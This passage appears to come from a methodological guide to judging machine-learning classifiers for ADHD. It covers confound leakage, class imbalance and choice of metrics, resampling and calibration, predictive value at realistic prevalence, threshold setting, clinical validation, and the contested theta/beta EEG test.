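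Regression may also leave some effects of head movement in the data, because a straight line cannot describe all of them. *Getting the nod* (Frew, Samara and colleagues, 2022) studied 1,388 people aged 5 to 21 and found that those who moved the most also moved in a different pattern. Subtracting the effect of average movement could leave signs of that pattern in the scans.

### When removing a confound adds information

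Regressing out a confound can even make it easier for a model to use. Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Confound-leakage* with speech recordings from 126 people, half of them with ADHD. They used a random forest with 6,016 features from each recording. They regressed out age, sex, education and depression, fitting the regression on the training folds only.

| Features | AUC |
|---|---|
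| Original | 0.71 |
| After removing all four confounds | 0.86 |
| After removing depression only | 0.91 |
| Shuffled between people, after removing depression | 0.84 |

Removing a confound should usually make prediction harder, because it takes away a clue. An improvement can be genuine if the confound was hiding a real signal, but the last row shows that this wasn't the main reason here. Shuffling had destroyed any connection between speech and ADHD, so the 0.84 must have come from the correction. Depression scores correlated with the diagnosis at 0.61, and the regression had put information about them into the features.

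A feature with only two values shows how this can happen. Suppose that 50% of people with depression and 48% of everyone else score 1 on some feature, and the rest score 0. When the confound is also a yes-or-no variable, regression simply subtracts each group's average:

| | Score of 1 becomes | Score of 0 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| With depression | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| Without depression | 0.52 | −0.48 |

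The original feature contained almost no information about depression, but the corrected one identifies everyone who has it. A decision tree can separate 0.50 from 0.52 as easily as 0 from 1. The correction uses the test participants' own depression scores, so their corrected features also show who has depression. The speech features were continuous, and Hamdan and colleagues think the uneven distributions of those features caused the leak there.

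In their tests on other datasets, linear models did not benefit from this kind of leakage, but decision trees, random forests and a small neural network often did. The risk also grew with the number of features, which is a concern for functional connectivity. The network CORE, for example, uses connectivity values that its developers corrected for age, sex and head movement. Those confounds are probably less closely related to ADHD than depression was in the speech data, but the same check would still be worthwhile.

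Removing confounds does not always change the results much. *Exploring voice as a digital phenotype in adults with ADHD* repeated its analyses without removing confounds, and the AUC changed by at most 0.05. In *Pitfalls in using ML to predict cognitive function performance*, predictions improved slightly after the researchers removed sex, age and education, and they attributed the improvement to leakage.

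Hamdan and colleagues recommend four steps for anyone who combines regression with a non-linear model:

- Measure how strongly each confound is related to the features and to the diagnosis.
- Compare the model's performance with and without the correction, and investigate any improvement.
- Shuffle the features between people, apply the correction and retrain. A score above guessing points to leakage.
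- If leakage seems likely, consider another method, such as matching.

They add that no known procedure can completely rule out this kind of leakage and that the alternatives have problems too. For instance, matching can raise test accuracy by removing the people who are hardest to classify.

### Comparing the model with its confounds

A confound-only baseline takes very little work and keeps everyone in the sample. The developer trains a simple classifier on age, sex, IQ, average movement and the quality ratings, using the same people and cross-validation folds as the network. A third model should combine these confounds with the scans. If it clearly beats the baseline, the scans add information that the measured confounds do not provide.

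The comparison should include balanced accuracy. Eloyan and colleagues ran a baseline of this kind, which included site but not head movement. Adding scan features raised one model's score from 71 to 75%. Its specificity rose from 89 to 97%, but its sensitivity fell from 44 to 35%, so balanced accuracy stayed at about 66%. With the scan features, the model mainly classified more people as controls, which the competition's scoring rewarded.

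A network can match the baseline without using the same information, so developers also need to check whether confounds affect its scores. They can calculate the AUC separately for boys and girls, since a network that only recognises sex would have an AUC of 0.5 in each group. They can also test whether controls who moved more get higher scores than those who moved less, because the diagnosis cannot explain a difference among controls. These checks need a large sample, and the 50 girls with ADHD among Brown and colleagues' 668 participants are too few to measure an AUC precisely.

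### Whether movement should count as a sign of ADHD

There is a reasonable case for letting a model use movement. Clinicians already ask parents and teachers about fidgeting, and a measurement could be more consistent than their recollections. QbTest, for example, records how much a child moves with a camera. The twin results suggest that movement in a scanner partly reflects the same inherited tendencies as inattention and hyperactivity, so treating all of it as error would be wrong.

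The same information is misleading if a paper claims its classifier found a brain marker. That claim could lead researchers to look for the cause of ADHD in connections that only appear weaker because children moved. Movement is also not specific to ADHD. Couvy-Duchesne and colleagues cite studies in which people with multiple sclerosis or stroke moved more than healthy people. Preparation also affects how much people move. Thomson and colleagues gave each child 30 minutes of practice in a mock scanner, and a clinic that skipped this would probably record more movement from everyone.

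Developers can therefore use movement if they describe the result as a behavioural test and judge it as one, by comparing the network with a camera or a wearable motion sensor on the same children. If the network is no more accurate, the clinic does not need the scanner. Developers who claim a brain marker need to show that the network can still tell people with ADHD from controls when both groups moved equally.

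## Checking class balance, the choice of measure and what a positive result means

A classifier can pass all the earlier checks and still look better than it is, because a single percentage can be high even when the classifier never identifies one group of patients. A classifier that does well in a study where half the people have ADHD can also be wrong about most of the schoolchildren it flags, because few schoolchildren have it.

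### A class with one test case

Only 5 of the 473 people in Rehman and colleagues' dataset had the hyperactive-impulsive presentation. Another 291 were controls, so labelling everyone a control would be 61.5% accurate. A 20% test set has about 95 people and should include about one of the five. If the split was random, there was about a one in three chance that it included none. The network's 94.2% accuracy is therefore almost no evidence of how well it identifies that presentation.

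These hypothetical results would give a similar accuracy:

| Class | People tested | Correct | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 58 | 57 | 98% |
| Combined | 23 | 22 | 96% |
| Inattentive | 13 | 11 | 85% |
| Hyperactive-impulsive | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Everyone | 95 | 90 | 94.7% (accuracy) |

Recall is the share of people in a class whom the network labels correctly. Balanced accuracy is the unweighted average of the recalls for all classes, and here it is 69.6%. If the network had labelled the one hyperactive-impulsive person correctly, balanced accuracy would have been 94.6%, while accuracy would have risen by only one percentage point.

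Many papers report a weighted average instead, which multiplies each class's recall by that class's share of the test set:

weighted recall = Σ (people in class / everyone) × (correct in class / people in class) = correct / everyone

Weighted recall weights each class's recall by the size of that class, so the class sizes cancel and the result is ordinary accuracy. The scikit-learn documentation page *sklearn.metrics.recall_score* states, "Weighted recall is equal to accuracy." Rehman and colleagues label their two-class results as weighted averages, and in their four-class results recall matches accuracy for all eight models. The recall column therefore adds nothing to the accuracy column, and readers need the paper's confusion matrices to see how the models did on each class.

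This class is too small for any performance measure to be reliable. Measuring a sensitivity of 90% to within ten percentage points takes about 35 people with this presentation, and the whole ADHD-200 training set has 11. Developers should leave the class out or merge it with another, and report which they did.

### What each measure hides

The winning entry in the ADHD-200 competition had a sensitivity of 21% and a specificity of 94%, so its apparent performance depends heavily on the choice of measure. The table below combines those rates with the approximate counts given earlier and treats ADHD as one class. True positives (TP) are people with ADHD whom a program flags, and false negatives (FN) are those it misses. False positives (FP) are controls it flags, and true negatives (TN) are controls it clears.

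| Measure | Formula | Winner | Everyone a control | Everyone ADHD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / everyone | 62% | 55% | 45% |
| Balanced accuracy | (sensitivity + specificity) / 2 | 57.5% | 50% | 50% |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 76% | Undefined | 45% |
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 0.34 | 0 | 0.62 |
| Matthews correlation | (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)] | 0.24 | 0 by convention | 0 by convention |

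Accuracy is easy to understand, but it can hide a classifier's ability to detect ADHD. The UCLA/Yale entry was no more accurate than calling everyone a control, yet *Insights into multimodal imaging classification of ADHD* reports that it correctly identified 33% of the people with ADHD and 79% of the controls. Its balanced accuracy was 56%, almost the same as the winner's.

Balanced accuracy is a good default for comparing studies with different class sizes. However, it does not show which group the errors fall in, so sensitivity and specificity should appear next to it. *The ADHD-200 Consortium* also plots the *J*-statistic for the competition entries. This is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, so it ranks entries in the same order as balanced accuracy. Teams from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the University of North Carolina did well on the *J*-statistic.

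F1 combines precision (positive predictive value) with sensitivity. It leaves out the controls whom the program correctly clears, so flagging everyone as having ADHD scores 0.62 and beats the winner's 0.34. F1 also depends on which class counts as positive. If "control" is the positive class, the winner's F1 rises to 0.73. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) assessed 32 measures, and F1 was the only one to fail both of its main criteria. F1 makes more sense in a search task, where the number of irrelevant documents the program skipped doesn't matter.

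The Matthews correlation is the ordinary correlation between a program's labels and the diagnoses, and ranges from −1 to 1. It uses all four counts, and a program that gives everyone the same label scores 0. But a value of 0.24 is hard to interpret, and the measure changes with the share of people who have ADHD. If the winner kept its sensitivity and specificity in a group where 5% had ADHD, its Matthews correlation would fall to 0.13 and its F1 to 0.18, while its balanced accuracy would stay the same.

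Readers should also check that a reported measure matches its name. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026) examined 71 studies of class imbalance. In 14 of them, the definition of at least one measure was wrong or could not be recovered. Two had reported balanced accuracy as AUC.

### AUC and precision-recall curves

The AUC is the best single number for comparing how well models rank people, because it does not depend on how common ADHD is. However, you can't tell from it how many false alarms a clinic would get.

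*Predicting childhood and adolescent attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder onset* (Garcia-Argibay, Zhang-James and colleagues, 2022) trained a small deep network on Swedish national records of 238,696 people, 5.4% of whom had ADHD. Its inputs included sex, failed school subjects, relatives with ADHD and parents' criminal convictions. The AUC was 0.75, but at the threshold needed to find 80% of the people with ADHD, fewer than 10% of those flagged had it.

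A precision-recall curve shows this by plotting precision against sensitivity at every threshold. The area under it (AUPRC) was 0.218 for the Swedish network, about four times what guessing would score, since guessing scores the share of people with ADHD, here about 0.054. In a study where half the people have ADHD, guessing would score 0.5. An AUPRC therefore means little without the prevalence, and AUPRCs from studies with different prevalences can't be compared directly.

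McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, prove that the AUPRC is not generally the better measure when one class is rare, though many researchers believe it is. Suppose a control scores just above a person with ADHD, and a developer corrects the order. The AUC rises by the same amount wherever the pair is in the ranking, while the AUPRC rises more if the pair is near the top. The AUPRC therefore suits a clinic that can assess only the few highest-scoring children. The AUC is better for general comparisons, or when missing a child with ADHD is a more serious error than wrongly flagging one without it.

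McDermott and colleagues also prove that the AUPRC can favour improvements in a subgroup where the condition is more common. Among children, ADHD is more common in boys, so choosing models by AUPRC could leave girls with a worse classifier. In their tests on real data, the effect was clear only when prevalence differed considerably between the subgroups. Precision-recall curves are also imprecise when the sample is small and the classes are very unequal, as *Resolving power* (2023) points out.

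### Weighting and resampling

A network trained on 950 controls and 50 people with ADHD can reach a low loss by giving almost everyone a low score. Developers have four common ways to give the smaller class more influence:

- Class weights multiply the loss for each person with ADHD, here by 19.
- Undersampling keeps 50 of the controls at random and discards the other 900.
- Oversampling adds 18 copies of each person with ADHD.
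- SMOTE creates 900 artificial people with ADHD.

SMOTE picks a real person *x* from the smaller class and one of that person's five nearest neighbours *y* in the same class, then places a new person at a random point between them:

new person = x + λ(y − x), with λ between 0 and 1

If *x* is a 9-year-old with an IQ of 100, *y* is an 11-year-old with an IQ of 110 and λ is 0.3, the new synthetic child is 9.6 years old with an IQ of 103. If sex is coded as 0 or 1, the basic formula can also give it a value of 0.3, so data that mix numbers and categories need a variant such as SMOTE-NC.

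SMOTE cannot add information that is missing from the real people's data. An 80% training set from Rehman and colleagues' data would have about four people with the hyperactive-impulsive presentation and 233 controls. Matching the number of controls would take 229 artificial data points, all on the six straight lines that join the four real ones.

Intharah and colleagues found that 68 of 69 papers proposing a successor to SMOTE reported their own method as the best overall. Independent tests are less favourable. The strongest evidence for resampling comes from a 2019 benchmark by Kovács, in which SMOTE raised the average AUC across 104 datasets from 0.857 to 0.900 for a support vector machine and from 0.812 to 0.881 for a decision tree. That benchmark did not include stronger models or a tuned threshold. When Intharah and colleagues tested random forests and boosted trees, SMOTE did not significantly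 change the AUC. Tuning the threshold on the training data, without any resampling, balanced sensitivity and specificity better than SMOTE did.

The same holds for clinical data. Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*, retrained models for ten medical prediction tasks with data from 605,842 patients. Oversampling lowered the AUC by 0.002, undersampling by 0.004 and SMOTE by 0.01. They tested only resampling to equal classes and warn that very small datasets might behave differently, which matters for ADHD research. Even so, the results suggest that resampling mostly shifts the decision threshold indirectly.

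ADHD studies provide little evidence that balancing the classes improves accuracy. In the 2020 version of their review, Zhang-James and colleagues found higher cross-validated accuracies in studies with balanced classes, but no significant difference among studies with a held-out test set. This weakens their suggestion that better handling of unequal classes helped raise accuracy over the years.

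A developer should therefore start with the original data and a tuned threshold, and add class weights if the network ignores the smaller class. Resampling is worth using only if it outperforms both on the same test participants, and it should be applied only within the training folds. SMOTE is a particularly poor choice for thousands of connectivity values, because it was less effective than undersampling on such data for most classifiers in work that Intharah and colleagues cite.

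### Calibration

Resampling to equalize the classes harms calibration, which accuracy and AUC do not measure. A network is well calibrated if about 20% of the people who score 0.20 have ADHD, about 60% of those who score 0.60 have it, and so on. A network trained on equal classes produces scores suited to a population in which half of people have ADHD, so its scores are too high wherever the condition is rarer.

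Garcia-Argibay and colleagues trained the Swedish network with a form of SMOTE, and its average predicted risk was 42% in a population where 5.4% had ADHD. A parent told that their child has a 42% risk would be badly misled, although the network might still rank the children reasonably well by risk.

For plain oversampling, undersampling or class weights, a simple formula can undo the shift. It uses odds, meaning *p*/(1 − *p*):

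corrected odds = model's odds × (real odds of ADHD / odds of ADHD in training)

If training used equal classes and 5% of children have ADHD, the correction divides the odds by 19, so a score of 0.50 becomes 0.05 and 0.80 becomes 0.17. Copying or weighting gives the same shift because 19 copies of a person add as much to the loss as one person with a weight of 19.

*The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) found that this formula does not work for SMOTE, which changes the mix of people within the smaller class as well as their number. In its tests on five datasets with two tree-based models, SMOTE did little damage to calibration, while undersampling did a lot. Andersen and colleagues reported more worrying results using the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (1 or 0), where lower is better. SMOTE raised the score from 0.027 to 0.043 for one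 boosted-tree model but from 0.067 to 0.225 for another, so developers can't assume that it will do little damage to their own model.

To check calibration, developers sort people by score, divide them into perhaps ten groups, and plot each group's average score against the share of its members who have ADHD. A well-calibrated model's points lie near the diagonal. With fewer than a few hundred people, each group is too small for the plot to show much.

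Platt scaling, also called logistic recalibration, can usually repair a poor result. The developer fits two numbers, *a* and *b*, on people whose data did not train the network:

ln(new odds) = a + b × ln(old odds)

The constant *a* moves all the scores up or down, and *b* corrects scores that are too extreme or not extreme enough. An overfitted network often needs a *b* below 1. With *a* = 0 and *b* = 0.5, for example, an overconfident score of 0.95 becomes 0.81. Isotonic regression is more flexible because it can fit any curve that never falls, but it needs data from more people. In *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, one of these two steps removed the damage with almost no loss in AUC. Andersen and colleagues cite earlier simulations in which recalibration did not always succeed, so developers should test the recalibrated scores on new people.

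A model must be recalibrated on people from the setting where it will be used. Even without resampling, a network trained on ADHD-200 learns from a sample in which 37% have ADHD, which differs from the rate in schools and in most clinics.

### From a study to 1,000 children

Estimates of how common ADHD is depend on how researchers count it. Popit, Serod and colleagues (2024), in *Prevalence of attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD)*, pooled 103 studies of children and adults and found a prevalence of 1.6% in medical registers, 5.0% in surveys, and 4.2 to 4.8% in studies that assessed people against diagnostic criteria. *A systematic meta-review of systematic reviews on attention deficit hyperactivity disorder* cites a higher figure for children and adolescents, 7.2%, from 175 studies done mostly in schools.

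*Incidence, prevalence, and global burden of attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder from 1990 to 2021* (Cortese, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives another low estimate, 1.78% of people under 20. The figure comes from the Global Burden of Disease study, whose regional estimates range from 0.8% in central sub-Saharan Africa to 5.4% in Australasia. Cortese, Kim and colleagues think 1.78% may be too low, partly because the study estimates prevalence for countries without data and partly because it includes research that used a narrower diagnosis, hyperkinetic disorder. A prevalence of 5% is a reasonable middle figure for unselected children.

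At 5%, 50 of every 1,000 children have ADHD and 950 do not. Suppose a classifier has 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity, a common minimum standard for an ADHD biomarker. It flags 40 of the 50 and also 20% of the 950, which is 190 children. Only 40 of the 230 flagged children have ADHD, so the positive predictive value is 17%. This is Bayes' rule, which in general form is

positive predictive value = sensitivity × prevalence / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

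The last column below repeats the calculation for a referral clinic where half the children have ADHD.

| Sensitivity and specificity | True positives per 1,000 at 5% | False positives per 1,000 at 5% | Predictive value at 5% | Predictive value at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21% and 94% (competition winner) | 10.5 | 57 | 16% | 78% |
| 65% and 65% | 32.5 | 332.5 | 9% | 65% |
| 80% and 80% | 40 | 190 | 17% | 80% |
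| 99% and 99% | 49.5 | 9.5 | 84% | 99% |

Even with the 99% classifier, about one flagged child in six does not have ADHD. The predictive value also depends on prevalence, which is uncertain. For the 80% classifier, the predictive value would be 7% at a prevalence of 1.78% and 24% at 7.2%.

A negative result raises the probability that a child does not have ADHD by only a little. Of the 770 children the 80% classifier labels as not having ADHD, 760 (98.7%) do not have it, which is less than four percentage points above the 95% for all the children.

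The clinic column is probably too optimistic, because it assumes that specificity stays the same in the clinic. Most studies measure specificity on healthy volunteers, not on patients with conditions that resemble ADHD. *Measuring adult Attention Deficit Hyperactivity Disorder using the Quantified Behavior Test Plus* reports that the adult version of QbTest had a specificity of 83 to 85% among volunteers in two studies, but 57% in a third study of people being assessed for ADHD. The third study used a different scoring rule, which may explain part of the drop. With that study's sensitivity of 83% and a prevalence of 50%, a specificity of 57% gives a positive predictive value of 66%, compared with 85% if specificity had been 85%.

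### Choosing the threshold

A threshold of 0.5 is only a software default, and choosing the threshold with the best balanced accuracy is not much better. Van Calster and colleagues explain that this gives sensitivity and specificity equal weight, which is almost never right in medicine. The threshold should depend on what happens to people who are misclassified.

Suppose that flagged children get a full assessment and the others do not. Flagging a child makes sense when the expected harm of missing ADHD is greater than the expected harm of an unnecessary assessment. For a calibrated risk *p*, this gives

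threshold = harm of a false alarm / (harm of a false alarm + harm of a missed case)

If missing a child with ADHD is four times as bad as an unnecessary assessment, the probability threshold for a positive result is 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. If a positive result led straight to medication, a false alarm might be twice as bad as a missed case, and the threshold would be 2/(2 + 1), or 67%.

Net benefit shows whether using the classifier is worthwhile at that exchange rate:

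net benefit = (true positives − false positives × threshold / (1 − threshold)) / everyone

The table gives net benefit per 1,000 children for a classifier that can reach 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity. At a risk threshold of 20%, four false alarms offset the benefit of correctly identifying one child with ADHD. The rows for this threshold assume that the classifier's scores follow bell curves of equal width in children with and without ADHD.

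| Setting and rule | True positives | False positives | Net benefit per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unselected children, 80% and 80% | 40 | 190 | −7.5 |
| Unselected children, 20% risk threshold | 23 | 37 | 14 |
| Unselected children, assess everyone | 50 | 950 | −187.5 |
| Clinic, 80% and 80% | 400 | 100 | 375 |
| Clinic, 20% risk threshold | 476 | 246 | 414 |
| Clinic, assess everyone | 500 | 500 | 375 |

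Among unselected children, the usual cut-off, which gives 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity, has a negative net benefit, so using it is worse than assessing nobody. The classifier becomes useful if it flags fewer children, although it then misses more than half of those with ADHD. In the clinic, the usual cut-off is no better than assessing everyone, and the classifier helps only if it flags more children. The risk threshold is 20% in both places, but it corresponds to a different raw score in each, so a clinic cannot simply copy a cut-off from a published study.

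People will disagree about the four-to-one ratio. A family that has waited two years for an assessment may consider a missed case much more harmful than that, and a service with no spare appointments may consider it less harmful. Developers can plot net benefit over a range of thresholds that clinicians and families consider reasonable. Van Calster and colleagues recommend reporting this plot along with the AUC, a calibration plot and the spread of scores in each group. At 80% sensitivity and specificity, testing unselected children is better than testing nobody only for people who would accept at least 4.75 unnecessary assessments for each child with ADHD found.

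## Testing the model in the clinic before it is used for screening

The net-benefit figures above assume that a classifier keeps its sensitivity and specificity on new patients. Only studies of new patients can test this, and developers must first decide which patients to study. In *Evolution of deep learning for structural magnetic resonance imaging analysis*, a review of Alzheimer's research, Chen, Liu and Cheng (2026) distinguish a diagnostic aid, which is for people with symptoms, from screening, which is offered to a broader group that may have none. They add that accuracy on a balanced sample of patients and healthy people is not enough to support a claim about screening.

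The studies below are ordered from least to most expensive, so a weak model should fail before it affects anyone's care. The stopping rules are suggestions, and developers should set their own before they collect any data.

| Study | Question | Stop if |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | Can an outsider run the finished model on raw data and get the same answers? | The answers differ, or any setting is still undecided |
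| External validation | Does it work on people whom others recruited elsewhere? | It does no better than age, sex, IQ and head movement |
| Consecutive referrals with blinded diagnosis | Can it tell ADHD from the other problems a clinic sees? | The interval for sensitivity or specificity extends below the agreed minimum |
| Comparison with rating scales | Does it add anything to a questionnaire? | The gain could be too small to justify the cost |
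| Randomised trial | Do patients get better or quicker decisions? | They don't, or more of the decisions are wrong |
| Monitoring after release | Does it still work? | Accuracy falls below the agreed minimum (withdraw the model) |

### Freezing the model and sending it elsewhere

To freeze a model, the developers have to fix the network's weights, the preprocessing software and its version, the rule for unusable scans, and the threshold. If they adjust the threshold after seeing the new results, they have made a new model and need to test it on new people.

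External validation works best when the developers send the model to an outside team and never receive that team's data. The outside team runs the model once on every participant and reports the results, good or bad. The results should include the people for whom the model produced no classification.

Chen and colleagues describe several Alzheimer's networks that did reasonably well on a second public dataset. They don't count this as evidence that the networks are clinically useful, because the participants were research volunteers and nobody had checked how the predictions would work in routine care. An ADHD network that passed a test on another research collection would have the same limitation.

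### Why healthy volunteers are the wrong comparison group

Children referred to an ADHD clinic almost always have some difficulty, and those who leave without the diagnosis often have anxiety, autism, a learning disorder or a sleep problem. A network trained only on children with ADHD and healthy volunteers has not been trained to distinguish ADHD from these conditions. It may have learned to recognise children who are tired, worried or unwell, rather than ADHD specifically.

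A classifier trained on EEG could mistake other conditions for ADHD. Researchers have associated ADHD with stronger theta waves, which are slow, and weaker beta waves, which are faster. But theta also increases with drowsiness, so a child who sleeps badly could resemble a child with ADHD. *EEG Frequency Bands in Psychiatric Disorders* reports the same general pattern, more theta or less beta, in obsessive-compulsive disorder, schizophrenia and internet addiction.

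ADHD also often occurs together with these other conditions, so a study needs people with each combination. Suppose a network gives these results:

| Children | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| ADHD and anxiety | 85% |
| ADHD alone | 75% |
| Anxiety alone | 60% |
| Neither | 10% |

A study that used only healthy controls would report a specificity of 90%, but the same classifier would have a specificity of 40% in a clinic where every child without ADHD had anxiety. A clinic needs the second figure, which very few of the 236 studies in *Can neuroimaging-based machine learning deliver reliable ADHD classification?* could have measured.

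Without recruiting anyone, developers can get a first estimate of how often a frozen model wrongly flags ADHD by running it on data from young people in the Healthy Brain Network who have other diagnoses but not ADHD. A model that flags most of them is not ready for a clinical study.

The clinical study should enrol every eligible child in order of referral, because choosing clear cases makes the model's task easier. Every child needs the same full assessment, whatever the model's output. The assessors must not see that output, and the people running the model must not see the diagnosis. Otherwise one could influence the other, and agreement between them would be weak evidence that the model is accurate.

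### How disagreement between clinicians limits accuracy

Even a perfect classifier would disagree with some diagnoses, because clinicians disagree with each other. Researchers often measure agreement with Cohen's kappa (κ), which is 0 when two people agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree.

Published values for agreement between raters vary widely. In *Psychometric evaluation of the Clinical Interview for Externalizing Disorders (ILF-EXTERNAL)*, two raters using a structured interview agreed on 58 of 65 children, for a kappa of 0.78. Agreement was lower for preschool children in *Psychometric evaluation of a DSM-5-based semi-structured parent interview for externalizing disorders*, with kappas of 0.44 to 0.52 for the three presentations of ADHD. *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century*, an international survey of psychiatric disorders in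 general, found agreement of 0.48 on a similar scale when clinicians diagnosed written cases.

A simple model shows what these values imply. Assume that half the children have ADHD, that both assessors are equally good, that they are equally likely to err in either direction, and that their errors are independent. Each assessor is then right with probability

r = (1 + √κ) / 2

If an assessor's diagnoses are right with probability *r*, a perfect classifier would match them only that often. If a classifier is right with probability *a* and its errors are independent of the assessor's, its measured accuracy is *ar* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *r*), because it also matches the assessor when both are wrong.

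| Kappa | Measured accuracy of a perfect classifier | Measured accuracy of a classifier that is right 85% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.78 | 94% | 81% |
| 0.52 | 86% | 75% |
| 0.44 | 83% | 73% |

Developers sometimes defend a modest score by arguing that disagreement between assessors limits how well a classifier can score. This is a fair defence if they have measured the agreement. The limit also makes very high scores more suspicious, because a classifier can exceed it only by sharing the assessors' errors, for instance by using ratings from the same parent they interviewed. The limit is higher in studies that exclude doubtful cases, but their results are less relevant to a clinic.

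A panel makes the reference diagnosis more reliable. If three assessors are each right 86% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 95% of the time. The gain is smaller when all three read the same notes. The study should report how often the panel members disagreed before discussing the case, so readers can compare the model with a typical clinician.

### How many people a clinical study needs

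The formula given earlier for the size of a test set also works here. To estimate a sensitivity of 80% to within five percentage points, a study needs

n = 3.84 × 0.80 × 0.20 / 0.05² ≈ 246 people with ADHD

Finding 246 people with ADHD to measure sensitivity takes about 492 referrals in a clinic where half the referrals have ADHD. The other 246 can be used to measure specificity. Among unselected children, with a prevalence of 5%, finding 246 with ADHD takes about 4,900 children (246/0.05).

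Showing that the model meets a minimum standard is harder than estimating its performance. If the standard is 80% and the whole confidence interval has to lie above it, the model must find about 86% of the 246 people with ADHD.

Fully assessing 4,900 children would be expensive, so developers may want to assess only those whom the model flags. But sensitivity could not then be calculated, because the children with ADHD whom the model missed would never be found. A compromise is to assess everyone flagged and a random tenth of the rest. With 80% sensitivity and specificity, the model would clear about 3,790 children, including 49 with ADHD. The random tenth would contain about five of those 49, and each would count as ten in the sensitivity estimate. This saves roughly 3,400 assessments but increases the margin of error for sensitivity from five percentage points to about 14.

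### The precedent of the theta/beta ratio

One brain-based test for ADHD, the theta/beta ratio, has already been through much of this sequence. It is the strength of a person's theta waves (about 4 to 8 cycles per second) divided by that of their beta waves (about 13 to 30). Pulini and colleagues link its acceptance by US regulators to a series of papers that reported accuracies above 90%. One large early study reported 86% sensitivity and 98% specificity.

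The early studies included few people without ADHD. Pulini and colleagues calculate that two of the main ones, from 2001 and 2008, averaged 16 such people per age group. Even if a test correctly identifies all 16 as not having ADHD, the 95% confidence interval for its specificity extends down to 79%. In *Theta beta ratio in attention deficit hyperactivity disorder using a multiverse analysis*, Strzelczyk, Vetsch and Langer (2026) add that the foundational studies left out people who also had conditions such as anxiety, depression or a learning disorder, although 60 to 80% of people with ADHD have such a condition.

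In July 2013 the US medical-device regulator, the FDA (2013), allowed NEBA Health to sell an EEG system based on the ratio for use in patients aged 6 to 17. Under the order, clinicians may use it only as an aid, after completing an evaluation.

The company's trial was much better than most classifier studies. Innolitics' *NEBA SYSTEM*, which reproduces the FDA's review, describes consecutive patients at 13 US clinics, cut-offs fixed in an earlier study, and separate teams for the EEG and the clinical evaluation. A psychologist, a paediatrician and a psychiatrist then agreed on a reference diagnosis from each patient's file, without seeing the EEG result. These figures combine the review's counts for children and adolescents, and treat a clinician's "uncertain" as not ADHD:

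| | Clinician alone | Clinician with EEG |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 116 of 130 (89%) | 106 of 130 (82%) |
| Specificity | 52 of 145 (36%) | 136 of 145 (94%) |
| Accuracy | 168 of 275 (61%) | 242 of 275 (88%) |

Most of the improvement came from overruling clinicians' ADHD diagnoses. The clinicians had diagnosed ADHD in 209 patients, and the panel rejected 93 of those diagnoses. The EEG result contradicted 85 of the 93, but also 21 of the 116 that the panel accepted. *Integration of an EEG biomarker with a clinician's ADHD evaluation* (Snyder, Rugino and colleagues, 2015), the company's own account of the trial, suggests that the clinicians were overdiagnosing ADHD.

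That interpretation depends on the panel being right. Carlat (2014), in *The New FDA-Approved EEG Test for ADHD*, points out that the panel's members never met the patients. They did not see the parents' rating scales either. The trial also did not test whether a second clinician would have corrected the same diagnoses, and Pulini and colleagues note that it did not report the accuracy of the EEG alone.

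Only 275 of the trial's 364 recruits completed it, and 67 of the others were excluded from the analysis because they had no complete EEG recording. If those 67 are counted as patients the aid gave no answer for, it matched the panel for 242 of 342 patients, or 71%. About half of the 67 lacked a recording because of equipment faults, and a clinic could repeat the test in those cases. A team that needs 492 referrals and expects similar losses would need to recruit about 650.

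The American Academy of Neurology's *Practice Advisory* (2016, reaffirmed 2022) warns of serious harm from misdiagnosis. According to its abstract, clinicians should tell families that the ratio should not be used to confirm ADHD or to support further testing, except in research. The FDA had allowed both uses in 2013.

Later studies questioned the theta/beta ratio itself. In *Different Spectral Analysis Methods for the Theta/Beta Ratio Calculate Different Ratios* (2020), van Dijk, deBeus and colleagues computed it in several ways, and none distinguished people with ADHD from controls. Vincent Monastra, who had led the early studies, was a co-author.

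Strzelczyk and colleagues went much further in July 2026 with a multiverse analysis, which repeats a study with every reasonable combination of methods. They ran 576 analyses on an initial sample of 1,499 young people from the Healthy Brain Network, varying the frequency bands, electrodes, treatment of background activity and choice of participants. The ratio was significantly higher than in controls in 11 analyses for combined ADHD and in none for inattentive ADHD. If there were no real difference, chance would produce about 14 such results on average. Results were similar in a second sample of 381 people.

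The analysis also suggests why earlier studies disagreed. Recordings combine brain waves with background activity that is strongest at low frequencies. When this background falls more steeply with frequency, the ratio rises even if the brain waves are the same. Muscle activity and other recording artefacts can change the background, so children who move more may appear to have a higher ratio. The journal's editors rated the strength of the paper's evidence "exceptional", their highest grade.

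The multiverse analysis does not directly refute the company's trial, because the analysis compared people with ADHD to healthy controls rather than to other patients. An outside team would have to repeat the trial to check its result, but the company has not published its cut-offs. *Transdiagnostic EEG Signatures in ASD and ADHD*, a review from August 2026, still repeats the older claim that the ratio is raised in about 85 to 90% of unmedicated cases, though it warns that the estimate depends heavily on methods.

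A task force of the World Federation of ADHD set a standard in 2012 that would have guarded against this. As Zhang-James and colleagues summarise it, a useful biomarker needs at least 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity, confirmed by at least two independent studies. It should also be reliable, reproducible, cheap, non-invasive and easy to use. None of the measures the task force examined met the standard. The company's combined results of 82% and 94% would meet the first requirement, but the independent studies described here don't confirm them.

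### Girls, adults and minority groups

An overall result can hide poor performance in a group with few patients in the study. In the company's trial, 36% of the patients were female, 17% (about 47 patients) were African American and 4% were Hispanic or Latino. If half of the African American patients had ADHD, a sensitivity of 80% in that group would have a margin of error of 16 percentage points in either direction.

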